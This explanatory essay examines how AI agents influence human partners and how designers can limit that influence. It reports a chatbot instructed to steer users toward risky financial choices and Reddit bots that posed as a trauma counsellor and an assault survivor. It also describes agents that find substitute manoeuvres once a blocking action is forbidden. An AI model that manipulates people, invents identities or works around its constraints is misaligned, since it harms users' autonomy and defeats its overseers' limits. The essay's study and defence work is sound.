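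Overall, whatever they believed about their partner, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with humans. The bot did best when people thought it was human. When they knew it was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage, and the gap lasted through all 50 rounds even though the bot kept cooperating. The researchers told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made almost no difference. The lost cooperation probably reduced people's own earnings too, because those who cooperated more with bots also earned more (r = 0.58).

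Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues liken a policy of letting bots hide that they are bots to the screens that orchestras use at auditions, which keep juries from acting on prejudice. But the jury can see the screen and knows what it hides. People who had accepted such a policy would know that any partner might be a bot, and that suspicion could reduce cooperation. The experiment doesn't test this, because every participant received a definite statement about their partner. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hopes people will have a right to know they are dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

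### Exposing a manipulative chatbot

People who are told only that their partner is a machine don't learn how it tries to influence them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that labels manipulation during a conversation. People picked a topic, such as managing their money, and exchanged at least seven messages with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface warned half of the users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic, and those users could click to see the tactic, the phrase it appeared in and the hidden aim it might serve.

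The 250 people without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while the 238 with it moved 3.3 points (p < 0.001). This is a large effect, though some people may have been unwilling to report that a chatbot they knew to be manipulative had changed their minds. No group received only the initial warning, so the explanations may have added little to it. Everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether such labels would also put people off honest advice.

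People who are aware of influence don't always refuse it. Even with the labels, users showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages, and they confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than one in twenty. Their opinion of the chatbot's ethics fell more than their intention to follow its advice.

The interface worked because the chatbot had to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed those choices. The researchers also tried to have a language model detect tactics from the conversation alone. Its agreement with two human judges was barely above chance (0.010 to 0.106 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the judges agreed only moderately with each other (0.352 to 0.486). The kitchen agent chooses moves by their expected score and never names a tactic, so a similar interface would have nothing to display. Somebody would have to work out what the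 agent was doing from its behaviour, which is the step the language model failed at with the chatbot.

### When influence changes the willingness to consent

A partner who has played twenty games with an agent that leaves plates may say she likes it because she finds it useful, or just because she has got used to it. Her answer sounds the same either way, so we can't use it to determine whether she consents because the agent is useful or because its influence led her to consent.

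Approval was a poor guide in the chatbot experiment too. People without the interface rated the chatbot's advice 4.30 for bias on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.55 among those who saw the labels. They also trusted its intentions more, although it was pursuing the same harmful aims with both groups. If asked then to let it continue, they would probably have been more willing to agree than the people who knew what it was doing.

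Asking for consent before the first contact avoids this problem. But if the agent might change what the human partner wants, she has to consent without knowing what it's like to have the new preferences, and her consent binds her later self, who may object.

Some philosophers look for a firmer basis in people's preferences about their own preferences. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons characteristically want to have, or not to have, certain desires. An addict may crave a drug but wish he didn't, and in Frankfurt's view the craving can move him against his own will. This suggests that a machine agent may change what a person wants only in ways she wants to change. A cook who loves chopping but wishes she enjoyed plating could ask an agent to help her enjoy it more, while a cook who is content with her tastes could tell it not to change them.

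An agent could, however, influence these higher preferences too. Suppose a cook rates being someone who enjoys plating at 3 and being someone who enjoys chopping at 6. The rule forbids any push towards plating. But a kitchen assistant that can talk might spend some weeks praising people who enjoy plating until she rates being one of them at 7, and the rule would then allow the push. Adding preferences about those preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could influence them as well. The designers could hold her to the ratings she gave at the start, but then she could never change her mind about what sort of cook to be.

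Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order desires are still only desires, and that Frankfurt hadn't explained why they should have special authority. A higher-order desire can also be less trustworthy than the desire it concerns. A young man whose community has taught him to be ashamed of being gay may wish he had different desires, and few people would want an AI to grant that wish. Many people also have no settled view about which tastes they would like to have, especially for things as minor as onions and tomatoes.

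John Christman (1991) judges whether a preference is a person's own by its history. Roughly, it is hers if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. This test suits machines quite well, because designers could show her recordings of how the agent influenced her. But she would already have the new preference when she watched them, so Christman also requires that the process didn't impair her ability to reflect on it. That requirement is easy to apply to hypnosis but much harder to apply to a partner that has left plates within reach for a year.

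### What participants in influence studies are told

Researchers who study influence can't always explain a study fully beforehand, because participants who know what it is trying to change may behave differently. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information if the study couldn't work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are minimal, and they plan to explain the study to participants afterwards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no method without deception would work. It prohibits deceiving people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, and it lets participants withdraw their data once they learn of the deception.

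The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller describe a compromise between full disclosure and deception, which they call "authorized deception". Participants learn in advance that the researchers will mislead them about some details, and they decide whether to take part on that basis. In the second round of Berkeley recordings, the researchers came close to this by telling one player in each pair that she was missing some information.

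Smith and colleagues first told participants that they had instructed the chatbot to manipulate people and what its hidden aim was. They then asked participants to judge its advice again before explaining the purpose of the whole study. Both groups thought less of the advice after learning about the manipulation. But the researchers measured the belief itself only before and after the conversation, so the results don't show whether debriefing undid the 15-point shift in the group without labels. Both groups also left with less trust in AI assistants in general than they had at the start. That may be reasonable, but it is an effect of the study that outlasts the debriefing.

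Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without asking for their consent. Over four months, their AI bots posted 1,783 comments on the forum r/ChangeMyView, according to The Decoder. Members of this forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that the bots had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. iAfrica reported that the researchers' instructions falsely told the AI that the Reddit users had consented to the study and to the use of their data.

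According to a draft of the findings, the bots' comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people said a comment had changed their view. The moderators say they learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they told members in April 2025. They called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (2025), and pointed out that the forum bans undisclosed AI. Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands of the researchers.

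A university spokeswoman confirmed to the *Washington Post* that an ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand (Ho, 2025). The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers argued that their results would help people understand and resist AI manipulation, but they decided not to publish, so nobody else can check the figures. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical but defended transparent experiments in the public interest.

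The researchers' defence has some merit, because people who know they are in a study may be more alert than people reading a forum at home, and no member suspected the bots. But the case fits the Belmont conditions poorly, because it's hard to call the undisclosed risk minimal when a machine poses as a trauma counsellor to strangers whose histories nobody has checked.

The members had also accepted some influence by joining a forum where people try to change each other's minds. The bots only argued, so Carroll's example of a permission would have allowed them. But under the forum's rules, members had agreed to hear from people, or at least from machines that identified themselves. Readers give weight to a supposed assault survivor's account because they think she lived through it. Permission to argue would have to specify who may argue and whether they may invent a life story.

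## How can limits on influence be built into an agent?

A player may let an agent move objects but not stand in her way. Training the agent for the highest score won't make it keep to those limits, because the score doesn't depend on what she allowed. Engineers can instead restrict what the agent does or change what it earns reward for. Engineers have tested most of these methods only on simulated people.

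### Forbidding listed actions

The simplest limit is a list of things the agent may not do. Engineers can enforce it with action masking. The agent's neural network gives each action a score l, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of action i = exp(lᵢ) / the sum of exp(lⱼ) over all actions j

The program forbids an action by adding log(m) to its logit, where m is a number barely above zero. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) explains that this reduces the action's probability to effectively zero and redistributes it among the other actions. Suppose an agent beside the onions gives standing still a logit of 2, moving left 1 and moving right 0, and its other actions have negligible probability. It stands still 67% of the time. If the program forbids standing still, the agent moves left 73% of the time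 and right 27%.

Programmers mostly use masks to stop an agent from attempting impossible moves. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that training still works properly with a mask. It also shows that the training signal for a masked action's logit is zero, so the agent never learns that the action is bad. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the logit of a permitted action that turned out badly more than the logit of a forbidden one. If somebody removes the mask after training, nothing in the network reliably prevents the forbidden action.

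An agent that learns Q-values, as the Berkeley agents did, also needs the mask in its training formula. Otherwise, the highest Q-value in the next state can come from a forbidden move, and the agent will head for places where that move would have been useful, such as the tile in front of the onions.

A harder problem is that blocking a partner isn't one of the six actions in the cooking game. It consists of ordinary moves in the wrong place at the wrong time, so the designers have to write a test for it. For example, if they forbid standing still next to the onions while the partner is within three tiles, an agent could obstruct her just as well by pacing between two tiles.

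The agent could also find a different manoeuvre. Suppose blocking gains it 8 points and covering the nearby counters with plates gains 6, because the partner then has nowhere to put an onion down. If the designers forbid blocking, the agent will cover the counters instead. The rule lowers its score by 2 points and does little for the partner. A longer list of forbidden manoeuvres helps only with those somebody has thought of, and Hong and colleagues found no example of plate placement in their recordings. Masks are better suited to a few clearly defined dangers, such as a robot arm entering a marked area.

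### Capping the change in behaviour

Designers could instead limit how much the partner's behaviour changes, whatever the agent does to change it. For the plate example, the agent would maximise its expected reward subject to

| P(she delivers, given the agent's policy) − P(she delivers otherwise) | ≤ c

where c is the cap. Placing the plate raises her chance of delivering from 0.2 to 0.7, a shift of 0.5. If c is 0.3 and applies to the average over many soups, the agent can place the plate 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It keeps 3 of the 5 points that it would gain by always placing it.

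Whenever the agent does place the plate, it still influences the partner at full strength. A cap on each occasion would prevent this, but the agent could still influence her more weakly by leaving the plate further away. If that raised her chance by exactly 0.3 and the detour still lost 5 points, the agent would gain 20 × 0.3 − 5 = 1 point.

The cap is the same however the agent produces the shift. Standing in front of the onions would be allowed if it also raised her chance of delivering from 0.2 to 0.5, but giving her honest information might not be. A partner with no sore wrist would deliver every soup if she learned about the bonus, a shift of 0.8, so the agent could tell her the truth only three times in eight. A cap on behaviour therefore needs an exception for honest information, or it will restrict the most respectful kind of influence.

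To apply the cap, the designers must also estimate what she would have done otherwise. They can randomise whether the agent leaves the plate and compare how often she delivers in each case. Or they can train a model on recorded games to predict her next moves from the state and the agent's plan, then compare its predictions under two different plans. The model takes less work but can mislead. If recorded players tended to put plates down when their partner was already coming to serve, the model will overstate the plate's effect by including deliveries that would have happened anyway.

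The word "otherwise" is also ambiguous. Sagheb and colleagues list several existing measures of influence, including removing the robot and measuring how far people depart from their usual behaviour, but they don't consider every such departure meaningful. Without the agent in the kitchen, the partner would have to deliver every soup herself. By that standard, an agent that serves any soup is influencing her, and leaving her a plate brings her closer to what she would have done alone.

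*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) penalizes a robot car for inconveniencing a human driver. It measures the inconvenience against one of three alternatives, in which the robot car is absent, cooperates fully, or keeps going as it was. The choice of alternative can change what the car does. In one scenario, the driver wants to turn right. She could turn at once if the robot car were absent or cooperative, so under either of those alternatives a courteous car slows down and lets her go. If the robot car kept its speed, she would have to slow down anyway, so under that alternative making her wait adds no inconvenience, and the courteous car goes first.

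### Trading influence against trust

A limit can also apply to how a robot keeps its influence. Some of the methods for influencing drivers repeatedly relied on the robot being hard to predict. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, set a price on that. Their car estimates what the other driver believes about it, on a scale from 0 (it will push ahead) to 1 (it will give way). It then plans its merge to minimise

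β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The influence cost rises as the human driver comes to believe the car will give way easily, and the trust cost rises when the car drives erratically. At β = 1 only the influence cost counts, and at β = 0 only the trust cost does. The car must complete the merge whatever the value of β.

In a study by Mun and colleagues, participants trusted this car significantly more than cars that maintained influence by being unpredictable, and it performed the task about as well. Cars that optimised only for trust performed worse. The researchers also ran the method on a real vehicle, which got a human driver to yield in ten encounters in a row.

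This is useful evidence that a robot can influence people without confusing them. But the method limits only erratic driving, leaving the amount of influence unrestricted, and the designers set β rather than the human driver. The car still tries to make her believe that it won't give way. She may trust it more because it is predictable, yet still lose time whenever they meet.

### Penalising changes in preferences

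A cap on behaviour does not distinguish between people who act differently because their preferences have changed and people who act differently for other reasons. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) target preferences directly. They train a neural network to infer each user's current preferences from records of what the user saw and chose, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. Designers can then simulate a new recommender and predict how users' preferences would change under it before deploying it.

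Next, the designers pick changes in preference that they consider safe. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if she saw random content. They call the second "natural" because no recommender is choosing for her. A penalised recommender maximises

value by her current preferences + ν₁ × value by her initial preferences + ν₂ × value by her natural preferences

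where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. Content that pleases her only because the recommender has changed her taste scores well on the first term and badly on the others.

In the earlier example, the cook came to value plating after ten rounds of steering. Judged by her values at each moment, steering scored 520 and leaving her alone scored 500. Judged by her original values, which are also her natural ones here, steering scored 200 and leaving her alone scored 500. With both weights at 1, the totals are 920 for steering and 1,500 for leaving her alone, so the agent leaves her alone. If the two weights were equal, it would steer her only if each were below 1/30.

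Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who were more predictable when they held certain preferences, which created an incentive for the recommender to shift their preferences. The table shows the results for a recommender that planned ahead.

| Preferences used to judge the chosen content | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
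| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random content | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, users liked what they got but would have found it worthless by their original standards. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers describe that reduction as slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised system was also trained to do well on the measures in the two lower rows, so its high scores there show that the training worked, but not that these are the right standards.

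In a more realistic test, the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the true one. The penalty still worked, but the learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It ranked the two recommenders correctly, so a designer could use it to choose between them but shouldn't rely on its estimate of how harmless either one is. The study involved no real users, whose preferences nobody can observe directly.

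The choice of baseline is the weak point. Using people's initial preferences can lock in something harmful. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy thought patterns. Random content isn't neutral either, because in the simulation it moved users in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommender. A kitchen partner that acts at random would probably teach people to do everything themselves, which is a poor standard for teamwork.

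### Removing the reward for influence

A penalty requires the designers to decide which changes in a person are acceptable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid that decision by giving the agent no credit for reward it gains by changing the person. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

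The agent's action can raise its score by two routes:

action → kitchen → score

action → partner's state → score

An agent that maximises the score uses both. The new objective counts only the first. For each possible action, the designers calculate the score as if the partner's state had developed the way it would have after some default action. They also cut the indirect route in which the action changes the kitchen and the kitchen changes her. In symbols, let U(a, z) be the score after action a if her state is z, and let ā be the default:

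ordinary objective: U(a, z after a)

path-specific objective: U(a, z after ā)

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and the agent can push her into a river. An ordinary agent pushes her in and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective values the short way as though she were still blocking it, which would earn nothing, so it goes the long way. If she falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it can respond to changes in her position but gains nothing by causing them.

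A penalty for barging would also work here, as the researchers acknowledge, but only because the designers know about barging. The path-specific objective also covers any other way of moving her off the path.

In the kitchen, the result depends on what the designers treat as delicate. If they treat only the partner's taste for certain jobs as delicate, the agent can still leave plates, because a plate influences what she does without changing her tastes. If they treat everything she does as delicate, the agent calculates as if she ignored plates, so her chance of delivering stays at 0.2 whether or not one is beside her. Placing the plate is then worth 19 points and not placing it is worth 24, so the agent stops leaving plates.

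Freezing everything the partner does can be too restrictive. If the default is that the agent does nothing, then in Forced Coordination the agent earns no credit for passing an onion that its partner would pick up, and the pair may never make soup. A default of ordinary, helpful play would avoid this, but someone would have to define ordinary play.

A more serious gap in the method is that the agent can still change people as a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that cutting the causal path through a person rules out influencing her intentionally, under its own definition of intention. To address side effects, Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate state to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm.

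In their simulation of ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The new objective slowed this drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. It didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens those preferences whether or not its objective rewards the change.

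The calculation requires a simulator or further assumptions, because experiments alone can't show how much of the score came by each route, except for effects over a single timestep. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it by training with a deliberately wrong causal model, and they classify this method as hiding it. Influence would still raise the real score, so later retraining the agent on that score would bring the incentive back.

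### Staying unsure what the partner wants

All the methods so far leave the agent certain about its goal. In an assistance game, the agent's reward is the partner's reward function, which she knows and the agent doesn't. The agent has to learn what she wants from what she does or tells it, and until then it weighs the possibilities. This is one way to give agents the "proper uncertainty" that Hong and colleagues want.

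Suppose the agent knows that deliveries may hurt its partner's wrist, and let q be the probability that they do. If they don't, placing the plate gains 5 points. If they do, each delivery is as bad for her as losing 25 points, and placing the plate leaves her 7.5 points worse off. The agent can also ask her whether deliveries hurt, which takes time worth 1 point, and place the plate only if she says they don't.

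- Leave her alone: 0
- Place the plate: 5 − 12.5q
- Ask first: 4 − 5q

Asking is best when q is between 0.13 and 0.8. Below that range the agent places the plate, and above it the agent leaves her alone. Nobody had to program the agent to ask, because within that range the benefit of the answer outweighs the time it takes.

This works only if the agent considers the right possibilities. It won't ask about a sore wrist, for example, if its model doesn't include one. The agent can also mistake a lack of knowledge for a preference. A Berkeley player who kept fetching onions didn't know that tomato soups earned a bonus, and an agent that learned from her choices might conclude that she preferred onions. Asking may not help if the agent can also change what she wants. Existing alignment methods leave out this possibility, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

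Designers can protect the partner without knowing what she wants by rewarding the agent for keeping her options open. A simple version adds a bonus of λ × ln(n), where n is the number of useful jobs she can reach within a few steps. If she can reach four and the agent blocks one, the agent loses λ × (ln 4 − ln 3). With λ at 10, that is about 2.9 points, so the agent blocks the job only if it gains more than that by doing so. Leaving a plate doesn't block any of her jobs and may even add one.

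This bonus distinguishes the plate from blocking better than a cap on behaviour does, and it would discourage the warehouse robot from parking in front of the light boxes. But it treats all jobs as equally important to her, and it wouldn't stop the lying sales chatbot. A customer who believes the chatbot's story about its children can still refuse the loan, so n stays the same.

### Influence with a way out

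An agent that counts on influencing a person can hurt them if they don't respond. Two people reaching for the same mug will collide if each expects the other to choose something else. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) let a robot use its influence only while it can back out safely.

In a reach-avoid game, the robot tries to reach a target without ever entering a failure state, such as a collision. Let l(x) be zero or less at the target and g(x) be above zero in a failure state. The value of a state x is

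V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over robot moves of max over human moves of V(next x) } }

In the inner part, the robot chooses its best move against the human reply that hinders it most. If V(x) is zero or less, the robot can reach its target safely whatever the human does.

A robot that plans against the worst possible human behavior becomes very cautious. Pandya and colleagues have the robot plan only for human actions that a prediction model considers reasonably likely, given the robot's own plan. Suppose the robot plans to reach for the same bottle as a person. If the model predicts with high confidence that she will switch to a mug, the robot can go ahead. If she may well keep reaching for the bottle, the plan has to be safe in that case too. The robot updates these predictions as it observes her.

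The method, called SLIDE, was tested in 1,000 trials with two simulated arms and four objects. The simulated human tried to choose a different type of object than the robot did.

| Method | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Plans for the worst possible human | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predicts the human without using the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
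| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

The differences in collisions between the last three methods are small enough to be due to chance. When the human always pursued the robot's apparent goal, SLIDE's collision rate doubled to 3.8%, because the prediction model's training data included no such behavior. The safety guarantee is only approximate, since a neural network estimates V. No real people took part, and the data for the prediction model came from simulated humans.

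Even a perfect guarantee would cover only what the designers count as failure. SLIDE prevents collisions, but the person can still lose the bottle they wanted. A kitchen agent with the same constraint might always be able to step aside in time to avoid a collision and still get in its partner's way to the onions for the whole game.

### Testing before release

Since each method misses something, designers need to check what a finished agent does to people. One test is to pair the agent with partners who can't be influenced, like the scripted cook in the Berkeley study. If the agent's score doesn't drop, either it copes well with stubborn partners or influence mattered less than the designers thought.

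With a simulated human who never changed her goal, the SLIDE robot took 2.0 seconds on average, almost as fast as with a human it could influence, and collided no more often. That is reassuring for safety, but it raises some doubt about Pandya and colleagues' view that the robot was fast because of its influence. They didn't test the slower methods with the stubborn human, so it remains unclear how much of SLIDE's advantage came from influence.

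A second test removes the agent or replaces it with a neutral one and compares what people do. This requires a fair amount of data. If partners deliver 20 of 100 soups with a neutral agent and 50 of 100 with the new one, the estimated shift is 0.3 with a margin of error of about 0.13, so an agent that seems to meet a cap of 0.3 could easily exceed it. The true margin is wider if the soups come from only a few players, because each player has her own habits.

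The same comparison can show whether an agent has found a substitute for a forbidden act. Designers could train one agent with blocking masked and another without the mask, then count how often people fetch onions with each. If people fetch onions just as rarely with the masked agent, it has probably found another way to keep them away.

To test whether the influence lasts, the designers could have people play several games with the agent, then a few with a partner who never blocks anyone. They could then see whether people the agent had kept away from the onions still avoid them.

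Designers can also ask partners afterwards whether the agent tried to steer them, but people often miss influence, and some agree with whatever a question suggests. A comparison group helps correct for this tendency to agree, but it can't reveal influence that nobody noticed. If 45% of people say that the agent tried to steer them, and 30% say the same about a neutral agent, only the difference of 15 percentage points is evidence of steering.

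The experiment with the manipulative chatbot showed that ratings of trust need similar care. High ratings for a car like the one Mun and colleagues built are a good sign that people find it comfortable to drive beside. To learn whether people accept its influence, the researchers would have to tell them that the car plans its merges partly to make them yield, and then ask for their ratings again.
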